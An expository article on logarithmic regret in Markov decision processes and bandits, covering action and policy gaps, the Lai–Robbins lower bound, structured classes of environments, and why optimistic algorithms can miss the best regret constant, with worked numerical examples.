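# Logarithmic regret in Markov decision processes and how the assumed class of environments sets its constant

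## Regret, gaps and classes of environments

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of decision-making over time. At each step, a decision-maker observes the state of the environment and picks an action, and the environment gives a random reward and moves to a random next state. The probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Inventory control, queues and board games can all be modeled this way. Someone who knows the probabilities can compute the best way to act, called an optimal policy. In reinforcement learning, the probabilities are unknown at the start, so an algorithm (the learner) has to find out which actions are good by trying them, and it loses reward while it does so. Regret measures this loss as the expected reward an optimal policy would have collected minus the expected reward the learner collected.

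The best worst-case guarantees on regret over T steps grow like the square root of T. But in a fixed environment whose inferior actions are worse by a definite margin, regret can grow as slowly as a constant times log T. The constant depends on that environment and on which other environments the learner has to be prepared for.

### Policies, gain and bias

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, in the simplest case one fixed action per state. Policies are commonly compared in two settings. In the continuing setting, the process never stops, and a policy is judged by its gain, the long-run average reward per step. In the episodic setting, the process runs for H steps and then restarts in a state drawn from a fixed distribution. A policy may then also depend on the step h within the episode, and it is judged by its value, the expected total reward of an episode. Osband and Van Roy (2016)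 note in *On Lower Bounds for Regret in Reinforcement Learning* that the episodic setting is formally a special case of the continuing one, since the step counter can be made part of the state. The two literatures still use different quantities, so both sets of definitions are needed.

An example MDP has two states, 0 and 1. State 0 gives no reward and state 1 gives a reward of 1 per step. From state 1 the process returns to state 0 with probability 1/2, whatever the learner does. State 0 has two actions, "quick" and "slow". Quick leads to state 1 with probability 1/2 and slow with probability 1/4; otherwise the process stays in state 0. Under quick the process spends half its time in state 1, so the gain is 1/2. Under slow it spends a third of its time there, so the gain is 1/3.

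Gain ignores the starting point. Under quick, a run from state 1 and a run from state 0 have the same long-run average, but the run from state 1 collects, in expectation, exactly 1 more in total. Bias records this head start. The optimal gain g and the optimal bias b together solve the Bellman equation, in which r is the mean reward and p the transition probability:

g + b(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) b(s′) ]

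Setting b(0) = 0 and b(1) = 1 gives 1/2 = max(1/2, 1/4) in state 0 and 3/2 = 1 + 1/2 in state 1. Both equalities still hold if we add the same number to both biases, so only differences between biases matter. The largest difference is the bias span, sp, which is 1 here.

Policies with the same gain can have different biases. Boone (2024), in *Optimal Regrets in Markov Decision Processes*, gives a process in which the first step yields a reward of 10 or 0, depending on the action, and every later step yields a reward of 1. Both choices have gain 1, but their biases in the first state are 9 and −1, which differ by the 10 in first-step reward.

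Two properties of an MDP affect what a learner can find out. An MDP is ergodic if every policy keeps visiting every state, as in the two-state example. It is communicating if, for any two states, some policy leads from the first to the second, which is a much weaker condition. Boone and Maillard (2025), in *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes*, give an example with ten states in two linked loops, one with a reward of 2 per step and the other with a reward of 1. A learner can always move between the loops, so the MDP is communicating, but it isn't ergodic, because a policy that stays in the better loop never visits the other one again. In a communicating MDP, the optimal gain is the same from every starting state.

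### Action gaps and policy gaps

The action gap is the loss from taking one action now and acting optimally afterwards. In the continuing setting it is the slack in the Bellman equation:

Δ(s, a) = g + b(s) − r(s, a) − Σ p(s′ | s, a) b(s′)

An optimal action has gap 0. The action Slow in state 0 has gap 1/2 + 0 − 0 − 1/4 = 1/4. In the episodic setting, the gap is Δ_h(s, a) = V_h(s) − Q_h(s, a), where V_h(s) is the best expected reward from step h to the end of the episode and Q_h(s, a) is the same quantity when the first action must be a. The minimum gap is the smallest nonzero action gap.

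The policy gap compares whole policies. It is the value of an optimal policy minus the value of the given one, and in the continuing setting the same difference between gains. Tirinzoni, Pirotta and Lazaric (2021), in *A Fully Problem-Dependent Regret Lower Bound for Finite-Horizon MDPs*, link the two notions by an identity. If ρ_h(s, a) is the probability that policy π is in state s and takes action a at step h, then

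policy gap of π = Σ over h, s, a of ρ_h(s, a) Δ_h(s, a)

This holds because, at each step of an episode under π, the best expected total reward still achievable for the episode drops on average by the action gap. Summing these average drops over the episode cancels the intermediate values and leaves the optimal value minus the value of π, which is the episode's regret.

We can check the identity on the two-state example with H = 3 and a start in state 0. Always playing quick collects 0 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 in expectation. Always playing slow collects 0 + 0.25 + 0.3125 = 0.5625, so its policy gap is 0.4375. In state 0, slow has an action gap of 0.25 at steps 1 and 2, and of 0 at step 3, where the action can no longer affect future rewards. The slow policy is in state 0 with probability 1 at step 1 and 0.75 at step 2. Weighting the action gaps by these probabilities gives 0.25 + 0.1875 = 0.4375,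 which equals the policy gap.

In the continuing setting, the weights are long-run visiting frequencies. The slow policy spends two thirds of its time in state 0, and 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/6 = 1/2 − 1/3.

A policy that errs only in states it never reaches has a policy gap of zero, however bad those errors would be. In an ergodic MDP, changing an optimal policy at a single state lowers its gain by the action gap times a visit frequency below one, so policy gaps can be much smaller than the action gaps behind them. This matters when a regret bound divides by a gap. *Non-Asymptotic Gap-Dependent Regret Bounds for Tabular MDPs* (Simchowitz and Jamieson, 2019) compares its bound with an older one that divides by the difference in gain between the best and second-best policies. The newer bound uses the individual action gaps, apart from one term that depends on the minimum gap.

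### What regret adds up

In the continuing setting, expected regret after T steps is T·g minus the expected total reward. It is nearly the same thing as the expected sum of the action gaps the learner has incurred along its path. Rearranging the definition of the gap gives, for a single step, g − r(s, a) = Δ(s, a) − b(s) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) b(s′). Summed over time, the bias terms cancel except the first and the last. Hence

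expected regret = expected sum of gaps + expected b(last state) − b(first state)

and Boone and Maillard conclude that the two quantities never differ by more than sp. The leftover is real but harmless. In the two-state example the optimal policy itself has expected regret 1/2 at every T if it starts in state 0, and −1/2 if it starts in state 1. Episodic regret has no such leftover. It is the sum over episodes of the policy gaps of the policies played, and by the identity its expectation is exactly the expected sum of action gaps.

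The sum of gaps is convenient for theory because it never decreases, and it increases only when the learner takes a suboptimal action. One can therefore bound regret by counting visits to suboptimal state-action pairs.

Realised regret, T·g minus the reward collected in one run, can vary by order √T even when expected regret is only logarithmic. *Concentration of Cumulative Reward in Markov Decision Processes* (Sayedana, Caines and Mahajan, 2024) proves that with probability at least 1 − δ the total reward of a fixed policy lies within K√(2T log(2/δ)) + sp of T times its gain. Here K is the largest amount by which the bias of the next state can differ from its expectation, and sp is the span of that policy's bias. For quick in the two-state example K = 1/2, so over a million steps the bound puts at least 95 percent of runs within about 1,360 of the average. The actual standard deviation is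 500, because under quick each next state is a fair coin toss. An optimal policy will therefore often finish several hundred above or below its own average, and one cannot reliably tell from a single run whether a learner's expected regret is 50 or zero. Running longer does not help, since by the law of the iterated logarithm the deviations keep returning to the order of √(T log log T).

Sayedana and colleagues also treat a second version of realised regret, which compares the learner with the optimal policy under the same random events, such as the same sequence of customer demands in an inventory problem. An optimal policy then has zero regret. The two versions differ by the random fluctuation in the optimal policy's own total reward, and Sayedana and colleagues show that a bound of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, carries over from one to the other. The argument doesn't work for logarithmic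 bounds, because the fluctuation is much larger than the bound. Logarithmic regret results are therefore stated for expectations or sums of gaps.

A regret bound that holds with high probability can stay constant as the number of episodes grows, even when expected regret must grow logarithmically. *Understanding Gap-Dependent Regret for Optimism-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) proves that, in a family of episodic MDPs with linear structure, expected regret over K episodes must in some cases grow like log K divided by the minimum gap. Earlier bounds for the same family have log(1/δ) in place of log K, so they do not grow with K. The results are consistent because the earlier bounds allow a failure with probability δ, and in a failed run regret may grow in proportion to K. For the expected regret from failed runs to be negligible, δ must be around 1/K,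 which makes log(1/δ) about log K.

### How a square root and a logarithm can both be right

The simplest example is a bandit, which is an MDP with a single state. Here the learner repeatedly chooses between two actions ("arms"). Suppose the rewards are Gaussian with variance 1 and the mean rewards differ by Δ.

How quickly data can separate the two arms depends on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average evidence that one observation gives for the true distribution P against an alternative Q:

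KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log( P(x) / Q(x) )

with natural logarithms, and an integral in place of the sum for continuous distributions. Evidence adds up over independent observations, so ruling out Q with error probability δ takes roughly log(1/δ) / KL(P‖Q) of them. For two Gaussians of variance 1 whose means differ by Δ the divergence is Δ²/2, so halving the gap quadruples the data needed. In an MDP, one visit to a state-action pair yields the divergence between the transition distributions plus the divergence between the reward distributions. If the truth is that slow succeeds with probability 1/4 and the alternative is that it succeeds with probability 1/2, each try contributes 0.131. The divergence is not symmetric: with truth and alternative swapped it is 0.144.

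Jamieson, in *Some Notes on Multi-armed Bandits*, turns this into a bound with a deliberately naive algorithm that pulls each arm about 8 log(4/δ)/Δ² times, then commits to whichever looks better. Each exploratory pull of the worse arm adds Δ to the regret, for a total of about 8 log(4/δ)/Δ. The algorithm commits to the wrong arm with probability at most δ, which adds at most ΔT when it happens. Setting δ = 1/T makes the expected regret from this mistake at most Δ, so the total is at most Δ + 8 log(4T)/Δ. The algorithm needs to know Δ and T, which better algorithms avoid. Regret also can't exceed ΔT, the regret of playing the worse arm every time, so up to constants it is at most the smaller of ΔT and (log T)/Δ.

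For T = 1,000,000, log T is 13.8:

| Gap Δ | ΔT | (log T)/Δ | Smaller of the two | Jamieson's bound, constants included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 14 | 14 | 123 |
| 0.1 | 100,000 | 138 | 138 | 1,216 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 1,382 | 1,382 | 10,000 |
| 0.0037 | 3,700 | 3,734 | 3,700 | 3,700 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 13,816 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.0001 | 100 | 138,155 | 100 | 100 |

Large gaps are cheap because a few pulls reveal them. Tiny gaps are cheap because mistakes hardly cost anything. The expensive case is in between, where the two columns meet, at Δ = √(log T / T), and the regret there is √(T log T), about 3,700. (A finer analysis has log(TΔ²) instead of log T, and the extra logarithm under the root disappears.)

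When T grows to 100 million, the regret estimate for a fixed gap of 0.1 rises only from 138 to 184. The worst gap shrinks from 0.0037 to 0.00043, and the regret at that gap rises from 3,700 to about 43,000. The square root therefore describes the largest regret across the whole family of environments at each T. The environment with the largest regret changes as T grows, so no single environment's regret curve follows the square root.

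The lower bound for the worst case has the same structure. Osband and Van Roy reproduce a theorem that, for any algorithm, some A-armed bandit gives regret of at least √(AT)/24. In the hard instance, the adversary knows T and makes one arm better than the rest by an amount proportional to √(A/T). The rates of the two bounds agree, but their constants are far apart. With two arms and a million steps, the theorem guarantees a regret of at least 59, while Jamieson's upper bound peaks at about 11,000.

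The table also shows the limits of asymptotic results. At Δ = 0.001, the logarithmic formula gives 13,816 for a million steps, but no algorithm's regret can exceed 1,000. The logarithmic regime starts only once T exceeds roughly (log T)/Δ², here about 17 million steps. It can start far later in MDPs with many states. Simchowitz and Jamieson point out that some classical logarithmic bounds may hold only after a number of episodes exponential in the size of the problem. Their algorithm, StrongEuler, has a regret bound that holds for every number of steps and changes smoothly from the square-root rate to the logarithmic one, so nobody has to decide in advance which regime applies.

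Neither logarithmic nor square-root regret is always achievable. *Learning in Markovian bandits with non-observable states and constrained decision epochs* (2026) studies bandits whose arms have hidden internal states. In these bandits, the regret of every algorithm that switches arms rarely must grow faster than log T, although the growth can be made as close to log T as one likes. Square-root guarantees fail more severely, because no useful worst-case bound exists if the set of allowed environments is too large.

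### Classes and consistent algorithms

The last result depends on a set of allowed environments, and so do all the results above, though less visibly. Without such a set, the learning problem has a trivial solution. An algorithm that ignores its data and always plays slow loses 1/6 per step in the two-state example, or about 167,000 over a million steps. In another environment, where slow succeeds three times out of four, the same algorithm is optimal from the first step, and no algorithm that learns from its data can beat it. For any given environment, some rule that ignores its data has no regret, so it makes no sense to ask for the smallest possible regret in a single environment.

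We can rule out such algorithms by requiring decent performance across a class of environments. The class is the set of MDPs the learner treats as possible, which Boone and Maillard describe as the learner's assumptions about the hidden environment. An algorithm is consistent on a class if, in every environment of the class, its regret divided by T^η tends to zero for every η > 0. The stubborn rule is not consistent on any class that contains both environments just described. An algorithm with regret of order (log T)/Δ is consistent, but one known only to have regret of order √T might not be. The requirement is purely asymptotic. For example, T^0.1 is about 4 at a million steps, well below log T, and does not overtake log T until T is around 3 × 10^15.

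A consistent algorithm's regret in a given environment has a lower bound of the form constant × log T. The multiplier, called the regret constant, depends on both the environment and the class of environments on which the algorithm must be consistent. An algorithm that is consistent on a class is also consistent on every smaller class inside it, so shrinking the class never rules out an algorithm. The best achievable constant for a fixed environment can therefore only fall or stay the same.

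The constant on the logarithmic term can be zero. Bubeck, Perchet and Rigollet (2013) showed that a bandit learner told in advance the mean reward of the best arm and the minimum gap can keep its regret bounded. Without this knowledge, logarithmic growth is unavoidable on the same arms.

In MDPs the default is the independent-entries class, in which every state-action pair has its own unknown distribution and data on one pair give no information about another. For example, a queue with room for 20 customers, where a manager runs the server slowly or fast at each step, has 21 states and 2 actions, so 42 state-action pairs. Each pair has a distribution over 21 possible next states, which makes 840 free probabilities in total. In this class, a thousand observations at queue length 3 don't help predict what happens at length 4.

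The manager could assume more about the queue. Suppose the manager knows how the server behaves at each speed and what delays and speed cost. The only unknown in the class is then the arrival rate, the probability that a new customer arrives in a given step. Every step gives information about it, whatever the queue length or speed, even when the manager is doing what already looks best. The true queue is unchanged and belongs to both classes.

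The smaller class may exclude the true environment. If customers turn away when they see a long line, for example, arrivals depend on the queue length, which the one-parameter class does not allow. Consistency on that class then does not guarantee anything about the algorithm's performance.

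## One state: bandits with independent and linked arms

A bandit has no bias to track, so expected regret is the sum over arms of each arm's action gap times its expected number of pulls.

A bandit has two arms that pay either 1 or 0. Arm 1 pays 1 with probability 0.6 and arm 2 with probability 0.5, so the gap is 0.1. In the independent-entries class, each arm can have any success probability, regardless of the other's. A learner that plays only arm 1 gets a precise estimate of 0.6 and no information about arm 2. Its data fit the environment (0.6, 0.61), where arm 2 is better, exactly as well as the true one. An environment is confusing if it looks the same as the true one under optimal play but has a different optimal arm. The regret constant measures how much regret a learner must incur to rule out confusing environments.

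### The Lai–Robbins lower bound

Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, proved that the regret of a consistent algorithm, divided by log T, is in the limit at least

Σ over suboptimal arms a of Δ(a) / KL(P_a ‖ P*)

where P_a is the reward distribution of arm a and P* that of the best arm. (They use the word "consistent" for a weaker property, that the average reward converges to the best mean. Their condition for the theorem is the one defined earlier.) For the two arms above, the divergence is

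KL(0.5 ‖ 0.6) = 0.5 log(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.4) = 0.0204

so arm 2 needs about log T / 0.0204 = 49 log T pulls. Each costs 0.1, which gives a constant of about 4.9. At a million steps this comes to 677 pulls and a regret of 68.

The proof compares the same algorithm in two environments. In the true environment M, arm 2 has mean 0.5. In the alternative M′, arm 2 has mean q, slightly above 0.6, and arm 1 is unchanged. Let N be the number of times the algorithm pulls arm 2 in T steps.

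In M′, arm 2 is the best arm, so for any η > 0 a consistent algorithm pulls arm 1 fewer than T^η times on average once T is large. A run that pulls arm 2 only a few hundred times in T = 1,000,000 steps pulls arm 1 almost T times, so by Markov's inequality its probability in M′ is at most about T^η / T = T^(η−1).

The next step is the change of measure, which carries this probability over to M. The probability of any history of pulls and rewards in M is e^L times its probability in M′, where L is the sum, over the pulls of arm 2, of the log of the ratio of the observed reward's likelihood in M to its likelihood in M′. Pulls of arm 1 add nothing to L because arm 1 behaves identically in both environments, and the algorithm's choices add nothing because they depend only on the history so far. L measures the evidence collected against M′. If every history in a set has L ≤ c, the set is at most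 e^c times as likely in M as in M′.

Now suppose that the algorithm pulls arm 2 too rarely, fewer than (1 − δ) log T / KL times. In M, each pull adds KL(0.5 ‖ q) to L on average. By the law of large numbers, so few pulls almost never bring L above (1 − δ/2) log T. The probability of such a run in M is then at most about

T^(1−δ/2) × T^(η−1) = T^(η−δ/2)

which vanishes if we choose η below δ/2. So with probability approaching 1, the algorithm pulls arm 2 at least (1 − δ) log T / KL times. Letting δ shrink to zero and q approach 0.6 gives the theorem.

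The logarithm arises for the same reason as in Jamieson's upper bound. A mistake that adds regret proportional to T, here settling on arm 1 in M′, must have a probability of at most about 1/T.

Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz (2016), in *Explore First, Exploit Next*, compress the argument into one inequality. For any quantity Z between 0 and 1 that one can compute from the history,

Σ over a of E[N_a] KL(P_a ‖ P′_a) ≥ kl(E[Z], E′[Z])

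Here N_a counts the pulls of arm a, E and E′ are the expectations in M and M′, and kl is the divergence between two Bernoulli distributions with the given means. The left side is the expected evidence. Let Z be the share of pulls that go to arm 2. A consistent algorithm must keep Z close to 0 in M and close to 1 in M′, which raises the right side to about log T.

*Bounded Regret for Finite-Armed Structured Bandits* (Lattimore and Munos, 2014) quantifies the trade-off at a fixed T. For example, rewards might be Gaussian with variance 1, and two environments might have the same reward distribution for arm 1, with arm 2 worse than arm 1 by 0.1 in the first environment and better by 0.1 in the second. Over a million steps, an algorithm with a regret of 10 in the first environment must have a regret of at least about 900 in the second. Reducing the first regret to 5 raises the lower bound on the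 second to roughly 6,800.

The Lai–Robbins expression is only a limit as T grows, so regret can fall below it at finite T. Garivier and colleagues simulated Thompson sampling on six yes/no arms with success probabilities between 0.005 and 0.05. This algorithm draws an environment at random according to its current probability given the data, then plays the arm that is best in that environment. Its regret stayed below the Lai–Robbins expression unless T was extremely large, which they attribute to a negative correction of order log log T.

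Lai and Robbins also constructed rules that attain the constant. At each step, each rule compares the current leader with one other arm, taken in rotation, and pulls the other arm only if an upper confidence bound on its mean reaches the leader's estimated mean. This is a form of optimism, so optimism can be asymptotically optimal for independent arms.

### Two arms with a known link

Suppose the true environment is still (0.6, 0.5), but the learner knows that the two means add up to 1.1. It doesn't know either mean, the gap, or which arm is better. A confusing environment would need arm 1 at 0.6 and a better arm 2, but if arm 1 is at 0.6, the sum fixes arm 2 at 0.5. No confusing environment exists, so the constant is 0.

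In this case regret stays bounded. A reward x from arm 1 is an estimate of arm 1's mean, and so is 1.1 − x when the reward x comes from arm 2. Suppose a rule averages all these estimates and plays arm 1 whenever the average exceeds 0.55. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average after n pulls is on the wrong side of 0.55 with probability at most e^(−0.005n). Summing over all n gives at most about 200 expected wrong pulls, so the expected regret is at most about 20, however many steps are played.

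The rule is greedy, meaning it never explores on purpose. According to *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025), when the class has finitely many reward functions, the regret of greedy play grows more slowly than T exactly when the mean of a suboptimal arm is enough to identify it as suboptimal. If the two means are known to sum to 1.1, a mean of 0.5 for arm 2 implies a mean of 0.6 for arm 1, so arm 2 must be suboptimal. If the arms are independent, arm 1 could instead have a mean of 0.4, and a greedy learner can get stuck on arm 2.

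Other kinds of prior knowledge lead to other constants for the same two arms:

| What the learner knows | Confusing environments | Regret constant |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (independent arms) | 0.6 for arm 1, anything above 0.6 for arm 2 | 4.9 |
| The gap is 0.1 | (0.6, 0.7) | 1.15 |
| The best mean is 0.6 | none | 0 |
| The means add up to 1.1 | none | 0 |

If the gap between the arms is known to be 0.1 and arm 1 has mean 0.6, arm 2 must have mean 0.5 or 0.7. These two values are easier to tell apart than 0.5 and 0.6, with a divergence of 0.0872 per pull.

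The two zeros in the table differ in which algorithms achieve them. With a known sum, arm 1 is best as long as its mean is above 0.55, so a good enough estimate of that mean identifies the best arm. Lattimore and Munos prove that an optimistic algorithm has bounded regret whenever there is a margin like this. With a known best mean, the class contains (0.599, 0.6), (0.5999, 0.6) and so on, and no finite number of pulls of arm 1 excludes them all. Lattimore and Munos study an example of this kind in which their optimistic algorithm has logarithmic regret in an environment where their more cautious algorithm has bounded regret. This bounded regret contradicts a logarithmic lower bound that Bubeck and colleagues had stated for the example.

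### The formula for linked arms

In general, pulling one arm can yield evidence about several others, and the learner has to decide where to buy its evidence. Agrawal, Teneketzis and Anantharam (1989), in *Asymptotically efficient adaptive allocation schemes for controlled i.i.d. processes*, found the lower bound and a matching algorithm for a finite set of possible parameters. Graves and Lai (1997), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Choice of Control Laws in Controlled Markov-Chains*, allowed much more general parameter sets, and several states as well. Combes, Magureanu and Proutiere (2017), in *Minimal Exploration in Structured Stochastic Bandits*, give the bandit version in the form now in common use. The regret constant is the solution of

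minimise Σ over a of n_a Δ(a), with every n_a ≥ 0

subject to Σ over a of n_a KL(P_a ‖ P′_a) ≥ 1 for every confusing environment P′

Here n_a log T is the number of times the learner pulls arm a. The objective is the total gap incurred, and each constraint requires log T units of evidence against one confusing environment. Environments that differ from the truth on the optimal arm don't appear in the constraints, because the learner plays this arm nearly all the time and gathers evidence against them without adding regret. If several arms tie for best, a confusing environment must agree with the truth on all of them and have none of them as an optimal arm, as *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) explains.

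For independent arms, the formula reduces to the Lai–Robbins sum. The environments that are hardest to rule out differ from the true one in a single arm, so each suboptimal arm has its own constraint, which only pulls of that arm can satisfy.

A small example shows what changes when arms are linked. Let the class contain just two environments, the truth with means (0.6, 0.5, 0.3) and an alternative with means (0.6, 0.7, 0.02), again with rewards of 0 or 1. Arm 1 is the same in both, so the alternative is confusing. The learner can test for it with arm 2 or with arm 3:

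| | Arm 2 | Arm 3 |
|---|---|---|
| True mean | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Mean in the alternative | 0.7 | 0.02 |
| Gap | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Evidence per pull | 0.0872 | 0.577 |
| Pulls needed | 11.5 log T | 1.73 log T |
| Regret | 1.15 log T | 0.52 log T |

A pull of arm 3 adds three times as much regret as a pull of arm 2 but yields more than six times the evidence. Most of that evidence comes from successes, which are common enough under the truth and very rare under the alternative. Because there is only one constraint, mixing pulls of the two arms can't give lower regret than pulling arm 3 alone, so the constant is 0.52. An optimal learner pulls arm 3 about 24 times in a million steps, purely for information, since it is the worst arm in both environments.

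Combes and colleagues turned the formula into an algorithm, OSSB. It estimates the means, solves the minimisation for the estimated environment, and pulls whichever arm is furthest behind its target. When all arms have reached their targets, it plays the arm with the highest estimated mean. If the estimates are wrong, the targets are wrong too, so OSSB also pulls the least-played arm from time to time. With suitable settings its regret matches the lower bound in the limit. But Jun and Zhang (2020), in *Crush Optimism with Pessimism*, point out that these forced pulls never stop, so OSSB can't have bounded regret even where the constant is 0, as with the known sum.

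The difficulty of the minimisation depends on the class. Suppose the learner knows that the means rise to a single peak along a line of arms and then fall. If the true means are 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3, an outer arm could be best without creating a second peak only if its inner neighbour's mean were also above 0.6, and the tests on the inner arms already exclude this. Only the two neighbours of the best arm therefore need log T pulls, and the constant falls from 13.1 for independent arms to 9.8. When the class allows several peaks, the hardest alternative may flatten an existing peak so that adding a new one doesn't exceed the limit. Réveillard and Combes (2025) show in *Multimodal Bandits* that for 100 arms and up to five peaks, the set of confusing environments cannot be split into fewer than 100,000 convex pieces. They still found a practical way to compute the solution, and they show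 that testing only near the peaks is not optimal in general.

### Why optimism can miss the best constant

An optimistic learner plays the arm with the highest mean in any environment still compatible with its data. In the three-arm example, it plays arm 2, which has a possible mean of 0.7, while both environments remain plausible, and arm 1 once the data rule out the alternative. It never pulls arm 3, which is not the best arm in either environment, so its regret is at least 1.15 log T, with a constant more than twice the best possible. Thompson sampling never pulls arm 3 either, because it only plays arms that are best in some environment. This restriction is harmless with independent arms, since only pulls of an arm give information about that arm.

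The loss can be much larger than a factor of two. *The End of Optimism?* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2016) studies linear bandits, in which each arm is a known vector and its mean reward is the inner product with an unknown parameter vector θ. In a version of the paper's example, the arms are A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.99, 0.02), rewards are Gaussian with variance 1, and θ = (1, 0), so the means are 1, 0 and 0.99. Playing A gives information only about the first coordinate of θ, and C would be better than A if the second were above 0.5.

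Testing this with C requires distinguishing a mean of 0.99 from a mean of 1, which takes 20,000 log T pulls with a regret of 0.01 each, or 200 log T in total. Testing it with B requires distinguishing a mean of 0 from a mean of 0.5, which takes 8 log T pulls with a regret of 1 each, so the regret is 8 log T. Removing B would make the regret 25 times as large, even though B is a terrible arm.

An optimistic algorithm pulls B at first, because B might have a mean above 1. With confidence intervals of the usual width, √(2 log T / n) after n pulls, it rules this out after about 2 log T pulls and stops pulling B. But ruling out a second coordinate of 0.5 takes 8 log T pulls of B, so the rest of the evidence has to come from pulling C. The total regret is at least about 150 log T instead of 8 log T.

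Lattimore and Szepesvári prove that, for the usual confidence sets, this ratio can be made arbitrarily large by moving C closer to A. They give a similar but less formal argument for Thompson sampling. *Indexed Minimum Empirical Divergence-Based Algorithms for Linear Bandits* reports simulations with these three arms for several positions of C. In these 2024 experiments, algorithms that weigh the estimated gap against the information gained did much better than the standard optimistic algorithm and Thompson sampling.

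Methods similar to Thompson sampling can still benefit from links between arms. *MINTS* (2026) analyses one whose regret constant is never worse than the Lai–Robbins constant for independent Gaussian arms, whatever the class, and is the best possible for arms whose means have a single peak. For A, B and C, however, the general guarantee only bounds the constant by 2/1 + 2/0.01 = 202, well above 8.

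Jun and Zhang give an example in which a few arms act as a cheating code. Suppose there are 1,024 ordinary arms. One has mean 1 and the others 31/32, but any one of the others might have mean 33/32 instead. Ten further arms, with means of 0 or 1/2, encode the number of the best arm in binary. With Gaussian rewards of variance 1, checking each ordinary arm separately adds regret of 16 log T per arm, over 16,000 log T in total. Identifying the best arm from the code arms adds at most 80 log T. An optimistic algorithm never pulls the code arms, since none of them can be the best arm.

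But the same example also shows an advantage of optimism. A learner that sticks to the ordinary arms loses at most about 1/32 per step, while reading the code can lose up to a full unit per pull. If reading the code adds the full 80 log T to the regret, this is more than the ordinary arms could have lost until T reaches about 26,000. Jun and Zhang show that even an oracle that knows the true environment and follows the optimal proportions from the formula can have regret proportional to T if the environment is chosen badly for the given T. The standard optimistic algorithm keeps its square-root guarantee throughout this family. Jun and Zhang combine the advantages of both approaches for the cheating-code class, and leave open whether one algorithm can do so for every class.

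## Several states, every table entry independent

Action gaps include losses that come later, so the lower bound for bandits carries over almost unchanged to ergodic environments with several states, with action gaps replacing differences between mean rewards.

### A running example

The running example has two states, 1 and 2. The learner knows the rewards, which are 0 per step in state 1 and 1 per step in state 2. It does not know the transition probabilities of the two actions, a and b:

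| | Action a | Action b |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of moving from state 1 to state 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Chance of moving from state 2 to state 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Action a is better in both states, since it reaches state 2 sooner and stays there longer. If the learner always plays a, moves from 1 to 2 balance moves from 2 to 1 in the long run, so the share w of time in state 2 satisfies 0.5(1 − w) = 0.2w. This gives w = 5/7, which is also the gain.

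Since b is now an action, write bias(s) for the optimal bias of state s, and set bias(1) = 0. The Bellman equation for state 1 is 5/7 = 0.5 × bias(2), so bias(2) = 10/7, which is also the bias span. The equation for state 2 also holds, because 5/7 + 10/7 and 1 + 0.8 × 10/7 both equal 15/7.

In either state, the probability of moving to state 2 is 0.1 lower under action b than under action a. State 2 is worth 10/7 more than state 1, so the action gap is 1/7 in both states. Up to a bounded term, expected regret is the expected number of times the learner plays b, divided by 7.

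The policy gaps are less uniform. The gain is 2/3 when b is played only in state 1, 5/8 when it is played only in state 2, and 4/7 when it is played in both.

### The lower bound for any class

Ok, Proutiere and Tranos (2018), in *Exploration in Structured Reinforcement Learning*, state the formula for linked arms for ergodic environments with any finite number of states, and for any class. Write x for a state-action pair and M for the true environment. The expected regret of a consistent algorithm, divided by log T, is in the limit at least the solution of

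minimise Σ over x of n(x) Δ(x), with every n(x) ≥ 0

subject to Σ over x of n(x) KL(x; M‖M′) ≥ 1 for every confusing environment M′

As before, n(x) log T is the number of tries, now of the state-action pair x. Δ(x) is the action gap of x in M, and KL(x; M‖M′) is the divergence between the joint distributions of next state and reward at x in M and M′. With several states, M′ is confusing if it matches M at every optimal pair but none of M's optimal policies is optimal in M′. Any outcome that is possible in M must also be possible in M′, since otherwise a single observation could rule M′ out.

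The proof uses the change of measure from the bandit case with a different event. In an ergodic environment, a policy is optimal exactly when it picks an action with gap 0 in every state. So if M and M′ share no optimal policy, some state s has no action that is optimal in both. The event is that the learner visits s at least ρT times, for a small constant ρ, and plays actions that are suboptimal in M on at most √T of those visits. Under a consistent algorithm, this event is almost certain in M and very unlikely in M′, where it would mean playing a suboptimal action on nearly all of those visits. The rest of the argument is the same as for bandits.

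The constant ρ comes from ergodicity. Ok and colleagues use the fact that, whatever the learner does, the probability of visiting a given state fewer than ρT times falls exponentially in T. Ergodicity also explains why the formula has no term for regret from moving between states. A learner that wants to try b in state 1 can wait until the process is in state 1, which happens on a fixed share of steps, and the only extra loss is the gap of b. In other environments, the learner may have to leave the best part of the state space to collect evidence. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) addresses this case.

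### Why independent entries decouple the problem

In the independent-entries class, the general formula splits into a separate calculation for each suboptimal state-action pair, as it does for independent arms, although proving this takes more work when there are several states.

Take any confusing environment M′. An optimal policy of M has the same gain g and the same bias in M′, because the pairs it uses are the same in both. Suppose that in M′ no pair x = (s, action) satisfied

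r′(x) + Σ p′(s′ | x) bias(s′) > g + bias(s)

where r′ and p′ are the mean reward and transition probabilities of M′. Then g and bias would solve the Bellman equation of M′ too, and M's optimal policy would be optimal there, which contradicts the definition. So at least one pair x satisfies the inequality.

A third environment, M″, copies M′ at x and M everywhere else. Because the entries are independent, M″ is in the class. It is also confusing, since switching to x in state s and otherwise following an optimal policy of M earns a higher gain than g. Only tries of x give evidence against M″, and each gives exactly as much evidence against M′. A learner that has ruled out M″ has therefore also ruled out M′, so it is enough to consider environments that differ from M at one pair.

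The argument fails if the class links its entries, because M″ may then lie outside the class. For example, if transitions must vary smoothly between neighbouring states, a single entry can't change on its own.

The regret constant for independent entries is therefore

Σ over suboptimal x of Δ(x) / Kinf(x)

where Kinf(x) is the smallest KL divergence from the true distribution at x to one that satisfies the inequality above. Burnetas and Katehakis (1997), in *Optimal Adaptive Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, found this constant for known rewards, together with an algorithm that attains it. Ok and colleagues extended the bound to unknown rewards.

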